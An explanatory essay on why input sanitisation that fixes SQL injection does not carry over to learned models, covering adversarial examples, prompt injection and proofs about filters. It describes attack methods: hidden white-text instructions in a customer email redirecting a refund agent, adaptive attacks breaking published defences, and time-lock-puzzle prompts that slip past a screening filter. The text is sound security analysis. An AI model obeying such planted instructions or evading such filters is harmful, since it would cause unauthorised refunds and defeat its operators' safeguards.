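# Why securing AI differs from securing traditional software: unstructured inputs and the problem of input sanitisation

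## Input sanitisation, and what a learned model takes in

Input sanitisation means removing or neutralising the dangerous part of an input before a program processes it. Input validation means deciding whether an input is acceptable and rejecting it if not. Programmers often use "sanitisation" for both. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes sanitisation as identifying invalid inputs and then either refusing to process them or removing whatever might trigger a flaw. Most software that takes input from strangers relies on some version of this. The practice works poorly for software built around a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules that somebody wrote down.

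The shop receives input from customers through a payment form and an email address. The form has a menu of card types, a box for the customer's name and a box for delivery remarks. An AI assistant reads the emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. (Such an assistant is usually called an agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions.) A customer emails to say that her kettle arrived cracked, asks for her money back and attaches a photograph.

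### The form

Security engineers begin with the attack surface. NIST's *attack surface*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Every box on the form is such a point, and so are many things that a customer never notices. MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry on faulty input validation in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists cookies, request headers, file names, query results and email among the places where untrusted input gets in. The assistant's mailbox and the photograph are therefore part of the shop's attack surface too.

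The card type is the easy case, say a menu with three options. The customer's browser enforces the menu, but an attacker can bypass the browser and send the server any text, so the server has to compare what arrives with the three permitted values and reject everything else. This is an allowlist. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, prefers it to a denylist of forbidden values because an allowlist rejects by default anything the programmer failed to anticipate. MDN also separates syntactic validation, which checks that the input has the expected form (a number, for example), from semantic validation, which checks that the content lies within expected bounds. In MITRE's example, the word "boat" in a field for colours is valid text but not a colour. No honest customer could have picked a card type that the menu never offered, so MDN treats such a value as a strong sign of an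 attack.

Names are harder. The shop's program sends the customer's name to a database inside a command written in SQL, the language of database queries, where an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of quoted text. MITRE's *CWE-116* uses the surname O'Reilly to show the limits of validation. The name is legitimate and passes, but the program cannot paste it into the command unchanged, because the database would treat the apostrophe as the end of the name and read what follows as part of the command. An attack that exploits this is called an SQL injection. Stripping the apostrophe would lower the risk but record the wrong name. It is better to escape the apostrophe, which means marking it so that the database treats it as part of the name. A parameterised query is better still, because it fixes the structure of the command before the name arrives, so nothing in the name can be read as part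 of the command.

MDN advises sites that accept uploads to permit only the file types they need, cap file size, and preferably choose their own file names. For files whose content is undesirable or illegal, it recommends letting users report them and having a process for taking them down. This is sensible, but it works only after the site has accepted the file.

### Pixels, samples and tokens

A model receives the kettle photograph as a list of numbers. A digital colour image has three numbers for each pixel (the strength of red, green and blue), each usually from 0 to 255. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. There are $256^{150{,}528}$ such lists, a number with 362,508 digits. Nearly all would look like static, but every one is a well-formed image, so the decoder, the program that turns a file into pixel values, will accept any of them.

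Sound reaches a model in much the same way, as a list of thousands of samples per second, each giving the strength of the signal at one instant. Any list of samples within the permitted range is a playable recording.

A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The shop's software makes one sequence out of the developer's standing instructions about refunds, a staff member's request to deal with the morning's messages, and the customer's email. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) found it somewhat surprising that developers were building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 model by gluing strings together like this. The basic situation was the same in December 2025, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt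 injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C wrote that inside a language model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only ever the "next token". Developers can put markers between the parts or train models to give some parts priority, but David C counts both as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that has none.

The huge number of possible inputs does not by itself make sanitisation difficult. A one-line rule can test whether a string is a whole number, even though infinitely many strings pass. The box for delivery remarks accepts more different remarks than anyone could list, and the database stores each of them safely because it never acts on what a remark means. It copies the characters to a disk and back in the same way, whether the remark is "leave it with the neighbour" or "Refund every order since March".

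The shop pays for the assistant so that it will treat those two sentences differently. A request for a refund has to be able to cause a refund. Making the email inert, the way escaping neutralises an apostrophe, would also make the assistant useless.

### Three things "valid" can mean

"Is this input valid?" runs together several questions that the card-type menu never forced anyone to pull apart:

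1. Is it well formed? The file decodes, the text is text, the numbers lie in range.
2. Is it what it purports to be? The photograph shows this customer's kettle, in the state in which it reached her.
3. Will processing it cause harm?

Comparing the card type with the list of three accepted values is nearly all the checking it needs. The programmer wrote the code for those values and can work out what the program will do with each, so any value on the list is harmless. (The bank deals separately with whether the customer really holds that card.) For the photograph, however, the file decoder establishes only that the file is well formed.

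Evtimov and colleagues give examples of well-formed inputs that are not what they purport to be. A self-driving car's vision system should not mistake a printed or projected picture of a road sign for a real one, and a voice-command system should reject a recording of its owner. Nothing is wrong with the pixels or the audio samples in either case. Provenance, the record of where an input came from and how far its source is trusted, sometimes helps. For example, MITRE mentions cryptographic signatures, which can prove who sent a message. But a genuine email can do harm, because the customer who sent it may be the attacker, and a fake can be harmless, as when a customer attaches a picture from the manufacturer's website to show which model she bought.

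Whether a file is harmful also depends on how a particular model, connected to particular tools, responds to it, so a photograph that is safe today may become unsafe when the shop switches to a new model. This partly explains why Evtimov and colleagues, who had examined systems in commercial use, called input validity ill-defined for many of them.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers have studied one kind of harmful but well-formed input with mathematical precision. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, let $f$ be a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input, and let $x$ be an ordinary input with true label $y$. An adversarial example is an altered input $x'$ such that

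$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq y.$$

In the targeted version the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$, so the condition becomes $f(x') = t$. The bound $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a claim of robustness, and it has meaning only for a specified measure of distance. A common measure is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of one brightness step on that measure, the attacker can move each value up one, down one or not at all, which still leaves almost $3^{150{,}528}$ versions of the kettle photograph to choose from.

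The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give a chosen wrong label to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel value of $x + r$ within its legal range. This constraint keeps the search inside the set of well-formed images, so any result will pass a well-formedness check. Later methods do the same by clipping, which resets any value outside 0 to 255 to the nearest limit, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

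Szegedy and colleagues made every network they tried misclassify every sample, using changes that people could hardly see. As a control, they added random noise to images of handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the classifications correct. The changes their search found were about a sixteenth as large (a standard deviation of 0.06 against 1) but brought accuracy to zero, so the networks tolerated large random changes better than small changes in a chosen direction.

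Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple reason. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, giving $w^\top x$. If every value changes by $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. Input size matters in this one respect, because $n$ grows with the image while the budget $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. If the kettle photograph's pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of one brightness step (1/255) and an illustrative average weight size of 0.01 give a rise of about 5.9.

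Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were close enough. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the training cost $J$, which gives the direction in which each pixel would most increase the model's error:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\eta$ for the change to the image. One such step changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, even though the step was no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. The recipe's success with so little computation is decent evidence for the linear account, though it does not rule out other causes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the phenomenon in essentially the same way.

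If the shop used a classifier to confirm damage, a customer with an intact kettle could in principle alter her photograph until the classifier reported a crack. She could also send a picture of somebody else's broken kettle. A defender's claim covers only changes within the budget $\varepsilon$, but attackers can go beyond it. Evtimov and colleagues make this point about deployed systems generally, and so many people use "adversarial example" for any input built to produce a wrong output, with or without a nearby original.

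### Prompt injection

An attack through the email requires no calculus. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that if a developer asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an order to write something else, GPT-3 would follow that order. It still did so after he added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might be meant to trick the model. The next day, 12 September, Willison proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection. The term now refers to untrusted text that a language model follows as an instruction.

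In Goodside's direct version, the attacker types the text into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect version, in which the attacker plants the text in something the model will later read on somebody else's behalf. They found that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had allowed it to read the page. They listed email as another route and built an example hidden inside an image. In the shop's case, an attacker might use white text on a white background, below the complaint about the kettle, to instruct the assistant to refund a different amount to a different account. The member of staff who asked for help with the morning's messages would see an ordinary complaint. The attacker could also put the same instruction in the photograph as writing.

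Opinions differ on how closely adversarial examples and prompt injection are related. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate them in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy puts evasion, the heading that covers adversarial examples, under predictive AI, and puts direct and indirect prompt injection under generative AI. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that prompt injections are instances of the same problem that researchers had already studied for a decade. The mechanisms look different, since adversarial examples exploit a model's numerical sensitivity and prompt injection exploits its tendency to follow instructions. But the resemblance matters more to the person writing the input check, because both inputs are well formed and both do their damage through the model's response.

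### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose the shop now installs a filter that rejects any email containing one of the well-known phrases for overriding a model's instructions. It might score very well on a collection of last year's attacks. David C advises being wary of such filters, because an attacker can rephrase the instructions in endless ways. The proper test is an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of it. If the shop then changes the filter, the attacker is allowed to study the new version too.

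This is the normal standard in security, though it may seem generous to the attacker, and Nasr and colleagues trace it back to Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on ciphers. When they used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for language models, the attack success rate (here, the share of test cases in which the attack reached its goal) exceeded 90% for most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power and chose the attack to suit each defence, so their figures show whether a determined opponent can break a defence, but not how often customers of a kettle shop will try.

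A run of broken defences also doesn't prove that every defence must break. Willison had first hoped for something like a parameterised query for language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-slot solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers did SQL injection. It is reasonable for both to hedge, because the same failures would appear whether a reliable check for harm exists but hasn't been found, or no such check is possible for any system that must act on the meaning of what strangers send it. The remaining questions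 are how strong the case is that none is possible, and what a defender can still do if it holds.

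## Formal theory of structured input: why SQL injection has a complete fix

Willison and David C both compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which programmers know how to solve. The comparison is only useful if one knows why SQL injection has a solution. The solution rests on a few properties of SQL that one can state exactly, rather than on decades of patching or a good list of known attacks.

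### A query that escapes its apostrophes and still leaks

In 2006 Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave what they believed was the first formal definition of this kind of attack. Their example is an online store much like the kettle shop. One page takes a customer's name and a card type and returns the card numbers she has stored. The programmer knew about apostrophes, so the page escapes every apostrophe in both inputs. When John asks for his cards of type 2, the page builds a query with this condition:

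`WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2`

The card type is a number, so it has no quotation marks around it. Suppose a visitor bypasses the menu and sends "2 OR 1=1" as the card type. That text contains no apostrophe, so the escaping leaves it alone, and the condition becomes:

`WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1`

One equals one in every row of the table, so the database returns everybody's card numbers.

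An allowlist of card types would have stopped this attack. Su and Wassermann looked for what all such attacks have in common and found it in the parse tree, a diagram of how the parts of a query fit together under SQL's grammar.

In the tree for John's query, the condition has an AND at the top, with the comparison `uname='John'` on the left branch and `cardtype=2` on the right. Each comparison splits into a column name, an equals sign and a value. "John" sits under a node for the text inside quotation marks and "2" under a node for a number, so each user input fills one node exactly.

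SQL applies AND before OR, so the top node of the visitor's tree is an OR. Its left branch now holds John's entire condition, and its right branch holds `1=1`. The visitor's text consists of the last leaf of the left branch, the OR and the whole right branch. Only the top node covers all of that text, but it also covers `uname='John' AND cardtype=`, which the programmer wrote, so no node covers the visitor's text alone.

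### Turning the tree into a test

Su and Wassermann based their definition on this difference. Let $G = \langle V, \Sigma, S, R \rangle$ be the grammar of SQL, where $\Sigma$ is the set of basic symbols, $V$ the kinds of phrase built from them, $S$ the kind that makes up a whole query, and $R$ the rules for building them. The programmer chooses a set $U \subseteq V \cup \Sigma$ of the kinds of phrase a user may supply, such as numbers and pieces of text. A string is a valid syntactic form if some member of $U$ generates it.

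Now let the program build a query $q$ from user inputs $i_1, \dots, i_n$, after passing each input $i_k$ through a filter $f_k$ (here, the escaping of apostrophes). The query is an injection attack if both of these hold:

- $q$ has a valid parse tree $T_q$;
- for some $k$, the text $f_k(i_k)$ appears in $q$ but is not a valid syntactic form in $T_q$.

Requiring a valid tree excludes broken queries, which the database would refuse to run anyway. The words "in $T_q$" are needed because nobody can classify a string without looking at its place in the tree. For example, a command to delete a table is harmless text inside quotation marks but destructive outside them.

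A program that only sees the finished query can't tell which characters came from the user. Su and Wassermann therefore put markers around each input on arrival, say ⌊ and ⌋, and let the markers travel with the input into the query. They also extend the grammar. Wherever the old rules allowed a permitted phrase $u \in U$, the new rules allow $u$ either bare or between markers:

$$u^a \rightarrow u \;\mid\; \lfloor u \rfloor$$

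The markers may appear nowhere else. John's query now contains `cardtype=⌊2⌋`, which parses. The visitor's query contains `cardtype=⌊2 OR 1=1⌋`, which doesn't parse because the parser finds OR after the number, where it can accept only a closing marker. The checker blocks any query that fails to parse and passes the other queries to the database after removing their markers.

Su and Wassermann proved that, for any input, this procedure permits a query exactly when it is grammatical SQL and not an attack under their definition. For a common class of grammars, the checking time grows in proportion to the length of the query.

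They built the checker, SQLCHECK, and tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. Halfond and Orso, who had developed a different defence, supplied the test data. They had collected legitimate inputs, as well as attacks from security advisories and similar sources, and had confirmed that the attacks worked on unprotected versions of the applications. SQLCHECK blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests in each language. It took about 3 milliseconds per query, compared with 80 to 100 for a typical round trip over the internet at the time.

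A perfect score on old attacks would be weak evidence by itself because, as Su and Wassermann acknowledge, nobody had written these attacks to defeat SQLCHECK. They also knew how an attacker could defeat it. Their markers were random four-letter strings that excluded dictionary words, which left only 384,555 candidates, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The repair is to escape any marker that appears in the input, as one does with the apostrophe in O'Reilly. The proof is the main evidence that SQLCHECK works, and the test mostly shows that they had made no large mistake in programming it.

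### An argument about the definition

The proof depends on how an attack is defined, and in 2012 Ray and Ligatti argued in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* that the definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless queries. Suppose a query compares a stored PIN with whatever the user types, and the user types a call to a function that shuts the database down. The call fills one node of the tree exactly, so SQLCHECK can let it through. Another program might ask for a file name and a file extension separately and join them inside one pair of quotation marks. Neither input fills a node by itself, so SQLCHECK blocks the query even though it is harmless.

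A programmer can stop the function call by leaving function calls out of $U$. Ray and Ligatti doubt that programmers would know exactly which kinds of phrase to leave out, and note that a programmer might want to allow a given kind in some places and forbid it in others. They instead base their definition on finished values, such as numbers and quoted text, in which the database has nothing left to compute. An injection happens when any symbol from the user ends up outside such a value. By this definition, the function call is an attack and the file name isn't.

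This definition seems better, and it means that "no false positives or false negatives" always depended on a choice that somebody might dispute, namely which phrase types to trust. The dispute is manageable because the list of phrase types is short, and both sides can draw the tree for a given query and agree on what is in it.

Ray and Ligatti also proved, for a simplified version of SQL, that any program which always copies some untrusted input into its queries unchanged, without inspecting it, is open to injection. Their proof shows how to construct the attack. To prevent injection, a programmer must therefore inspect the input or stop copying it into the query.

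### Parameterised queries

A parameterised query does away with the copying. For the card page it works like this:

1. The programmer writes the query with placeholders where the values will go: `WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?`.
2. The database parses that text and builds the tree, with AND at the top. Each placeholder takes up a position that only a literal can fill, meaning a plain number or a piece of text.
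3. The program sends the name and the card type to the database separately from the query.
4. The database puts each value in its position and runs the query, without ever parsing the values as SQL.

If the visitor sends "2 OR 1=1" now, the database treats all of it as an odd value for a card type. Databases differ in how they handle text where they expect a number, but none will add an OR to a parse tree it has already built. Neither the program nor the database tries to recognise an attack at any step. The name O'Reilly goes in with its apostrophe intact, and knowing exactly how the defence works doesn't help an attacker.

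The fix depends on three conditions. SQL has a grammar, so a query has a definite structure. The database follows that grammar when it executes the query. The grammar also has positions for data that the database will store or compare but never execute. David C objects to treating prompt injection the same way because a language model has no such position.

Even ordinary software sometimes has to accept code as input. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a bug tracker that lets people save search conditions and run them later. A saved condition is a piece of SQL that the database has to execute, so a placeholder that accepts only literals won't work. The program can still mark the input and permit only conditions, which is why Su and Wassermann let the programmer choose $U$, the set of syntactic forms that input may take. Ray and Ligatti's example is phpMyAdmin, a tool in which administrators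 type whole database commands. Because the input is supposed to be code, the only remaining protection is to control who may use the tool.

A parameterised query guarantees that the input can't change the command, but not that the input is what it appears to be or that running the command does no harm. If a visitor types "John" into the name box, the query is well formed and returns John's cards, whether or not the visitor is allowed to see them. The program has to check that authorisation separately.

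### Valid input as a formal language

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues extended this way of thinking from SQL to every kind of input. A formal language is a set of strings. They propose that programmers treat a program's valid inputs as such a set and write a recogniser, a routine that accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. The recogniser checks each input before the rest of the program uses it. This approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

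Languages differ in how powerful a recogniser they need. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory, can check that a string is a date or a whole number. It can't check that parentheses balance when they may nest to any depth, because it would have to count without limit. A machine with a stack can check this, and it is powerful enough for the grammars of the common database engines. Many network protocols contain a field that gives the length of a later part of the message, and these need a more powerful machine still. For some languages, recognition is undecidable, which means no program can finish with a correct yes or no on every input.

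A recogniser that is too weak for its language leaves gaps. Sassaman and colleagues discuss several tools that approximated legitimate SQL queries with a finite-state machine. Wassermann and the other developers of one tool had defended the approximation by saying that they didn't encounter the kind of nesting such a machine can't handle in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found it in four places in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, including ordinary balanced parentheses. The tools had done well on the usual collections of attacks, but Sassaman and colleagues doubted that they would stop an attacker who targeted the mismatch between the machine and SQL.

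A recogniser with more power than it needs is also a risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use whatever computing power it has. The advice is therefore to design input formats that are as simple as the job allows and to match the recogniser's power to the format.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, reviews 47 security flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported between January 2015 and June 2016. It estimates that a design free of the input-handling mistakes it lists would have prevented 35 of them. Thirteen of those came mainly from shotgun parsing, where programmers scatter checks through the code that processes the input and hope that one of them catches each bad case. The estimate of 35 is probably generous, because Momot and colleagues advocate the method and were judging it in hindsight, but most of the flaws still had little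 to do with cryptography.

### Parser differentials

A check can be correct and still fail if the program it protects reads the input differently. This mismatch is called a parser differential. A well-known example involves website certificates. An attacker could ask a certificate authority to certify a name made up of a famous company's web address, a zero byte and a domain the attacker owned. The authority's software read the whole string and signed the certificate because the name ended in the attacker's domain. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the string, so they read only the company's address and accepted the attacker's certificate as valid for the company's site.

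Momot and colleagues describe a similar fault in Android phones. One component, written in Java, checked the signature on an application package, and another, written in C++, installed it. The two parsed the package format differently, so an attacker could get one set of contents verified and a different set installed. Part of the eventual fix was to make both steps use the same parser.

SQLCHECK has this weakness too. It uses its own copy of SQL's grammar, and its guarantee holds only if that copy agrees with the database's grammar. Sassaman and colleagues complain that Su and Wassermann, like most others who took this approach, offered no proof that the two agree. In their example, a validator that assumes every character is one byte may approve a string that the database, using a multi-byte encoding, reads as closing its quotation marks early. An earlier tool, Dejector, avoided the problem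 by using PostgreSQL's own grammar, but this tied it to one version of the database. Su and Wassermann had considered building their check into the database but decided against it, because programmers often move applications between databases and could lose the protection without noticing.

Parameterised queries avoid this problem because only the database parses the SQL, so no second parser can interpret it differently.

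For the simpler grammars, including those of the main database engines, an algorithm can test whether two parsers agree by deciding whether their grammars define the same language. No such algorithm can exist for context-free grammars in general, the broader family to which these belong. This is the main reason Momot and colleagues want input formats to stay within the simpler class. It also counts against protecting a vulnerable program with a separate monitor that screens its input. The monitor has to interpret each input as the program would, and Sassaman and colleagues argue that for complex inputs this replaces one undecidable problem with another. A similar difficulty arises when a person and an image classifier interpret the same picture differently.

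### Web pages, PDFs and fonts

Traditional software also uses some common formats that Sassaman and colleagues list as undecidable. One is the combination of HTML5 and CSS3, the languages of web pages and their styling, which can together run Rule 110, a simple system of cells that can carry out any computation. Another is PDF, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript programs. Momot and colleagues add TrueType fonts, which include small programs for scaling letters. A flaw that came to light in 2011 let such a program tamper with memory belonging to the core of the operating system.

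If the kettle customer attached a PDF of her receipt, no checker could always predict how the PDF would behave, even though the shop's system contains no AI. The contrast between securing AI and securing traditional software is therefore too broad. Traditional software accepts many inputs that can only fill a slot, like the card type, and others that can direct a computation, like the PDF. SQL injection has a complete fix because programmers can nearly always turn a value that could direct a computation into one that can only fill a slot.

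Sassaman and colleagues say that for an undecidable format no "good enough" engineering solution will work. That claim is stronger than the mathematics supports. Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every document and always finishes, but a cruder checker can still reject every PDF containing a script, including harmless order forms. This trades some usefulness for safety, and a shop that only wants receipts may lose little. Where users need the full format, the alternative is to confine what a document can do once it is open. Momot and colleagues are pessimistic about this too, and say that attempts to confine general-purpose languages have produced an endless supply of escapes.

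### Why SQL injection is still common

SQL injection has had a complete fix for two decades, yet it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to show visitors a page containing the attacker's code, ranks first. Three other kinds of injection are on the list. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and the last column below shows how many of each kind it contains.

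| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | Known exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| Code injection | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Command injection (general) | 23 | 13 | 2 |

The 2025 list from OWASP, a web security non-profit, gives a milder picture. It groups these weaknesses into one category, Injection, which fell from third place to fifth, according to the security company Invicti. *Injection (A05:2025)*, shoulder.dev's summary of the category, describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low-impact and SQL injection as infrequent but high-impact.

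Neither list cleanly measures whether programmers are getting better. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than the year before, in a set of 39,080 vulnerability records of all kinds. But MITRE also changed how it assigns records to categories, which probably explains much of the fall in general command injection. Submissions of all kinds to the public register of vulnerabilities also rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), so more records may mean that more people are looking. The lists do show that new reports of SQL injection keep arriving in large numbers.

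They don't show that the fix fails where programmers use it. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that CISA reviewed flaws from its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have appeared in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. That figure covers long-lived weaknesses of all kinds, not just injection. CISA blames their survival on organisational culture rather than technical difficulty. Momot and colleagues would put less of the blame on people. They think that telling programmers to be more careful doesn't help, and that it is better to choose designs in which the mistake is hard to make.

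SQL injection can be fixed completely partly because a program builds its queries in a limited number of places. The largest program in Su and Wassermann's test, a bookstore of a little over 9,000 lines, built complete database queries in 56 places. A team can eliminate SQL injection from that program by converting all 56 to parameterised queries, though the vulnerability can return if someone later adds a query built by concatenating strings.

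## Formal theory of learned models: whether a perfect filter can exist

A perfect filter for the kettle shop would reject every email and photograph that makes the assistant do harm, and accept all the rest. In one sense such a filter exists. There are only finitely many photographs of a given size, and for a fixed assistant and an agreed definition of harm, each one is either harmful or not, so a complete table of right answers exists as a mathematical object. Nobody could write it down, because even for small photographs it would have $256^{150{,}528}$ rows. The practical question is whether anyone can build a filter that gives the same answers with a practical amount of computation.

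SQLCHECK's guarantee came from SQL's grammar. A learned model has no such grammar, and several researchers have tried to prove that nothing can take its place. Their conclusions depend mostly on what they assume about the filter, the model or the attacker.

### Rejecting an altered photograph

Suppose the shop uses a classifier to sort photographs into cracked and intact kettles. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered photograph and labelling it correctly are closer in difficulty than they seem. Researchers have proposed many detectors because noticing that something is wrong and passing the photograph to a member of staff seems much easier than giving it the right label.

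Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, $\bot$, meaning "rejected". The detector is robust on a photograph $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it gives $x$ the correct label and gives every version within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ either the correct label or $\bot$. Requiring the correct label for $x$ itself rules out a detector that rejects everything. The distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

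From such a detector Tramèr builds a classifier with no option to reject. Given a possibly altered photograph $\hat{x}$, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector returns a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

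Now suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon,$$

so $x'$ lies in the region where the detector never gives a wrong label. A detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and at least as accurate on unaltered photographs. Coding theory has a similar result: a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

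Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, though it also rejects some unaltered photographs.

Step 2 has to search a region with 150,528 dimensions for an image that a neural network will accept. No known method does this reliably in a reasonable time, so nobody could use the resulting classifier. Its existence isn't new information either, because human eyesight already shows that robust classification is possible.

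The result still matters because the construction needs no extra training data. It takes a finished detector and uses more computation on each photograph, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers aren't limited by a lack of computation. Earlier researchers had proved that, for one artificial task, robustness requires more data however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, classifiers trained by the usual method could already get every training image right under attack, but they still failed on many new images. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether slow classifiers could be much more robust than fast ones. If they could, a very good detector would be less surprising.

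Tramèr then worked out what kind of classifier each of 14 published detectors implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier would have been far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% under attack at a budget of 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The construction would turn this into a classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector, for handwritten digits, was claimed to be robust to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could usually replace one digit with another.

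None of the papers on these detectors had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors with that kind of evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The reduction gives readers reason to doubt a detector before anyone has broken it.

Results for certified defences, whose developers prove their robustness instead of testing it, fit the factor of two well. The certified classifier Tramèr examined had a proven accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. This is modest support, because extra computation clearly helps with certification, and given enough time one could check every image in the region.

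The reduction means that a large advance in detection would also bring a large advance in classification, though the resulting classifier would be slow. It doesn't show that a robust detector is impossible. Any limit that holds for all classifiers, however slow, also holds for detectors at twice the budget. The proof applies only to attacks within a distance budget, so it doesn't cover a customer who sends a picture of somebody else's broken kettle. It also doesn't cover an attacker who pastes a conspicuous patch onto the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. An email with a planted instruction is usually not a slight alteration of a harmless original, so prompt injection needs a different argument.

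### A weak filter in front of a strong model

A company that runs a large model may put a smaller, faster program in front of it to screen prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a filter can always be made to work. They considered users who try to get dangerous content from a chatbot, such as bomb-making instructions, rather than strangers who plant commands in someone else's email. The filter can learn from real data and from querying the model in advance, but in use it has no access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. It must also let innocent prompts through.

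Ball and colleagues proved that for some models no such filter works, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can encrypt quickly but that nobody else can read without doing a set amount of computation first. The version in their proof comes from Rivest, Shamir and Wagner in 1996. The sender picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $n$ and a number $r$, and derives the encryption key from

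$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times in a row, taking the remainder after division by $n$ each time. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The sender, who knows $p$ and $q$, can instead replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, if $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, an outsider needs ten squarings modulo 77 to get 16. The sender divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$. Nobody has proved that outsiders lack a shortcut, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades.

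The attack hides a puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that only the puzzle's solution reveals. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the whole package looks like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker runs such a program but feeds it the package in place of the random bits, and out comes a prompt that reads like any other.
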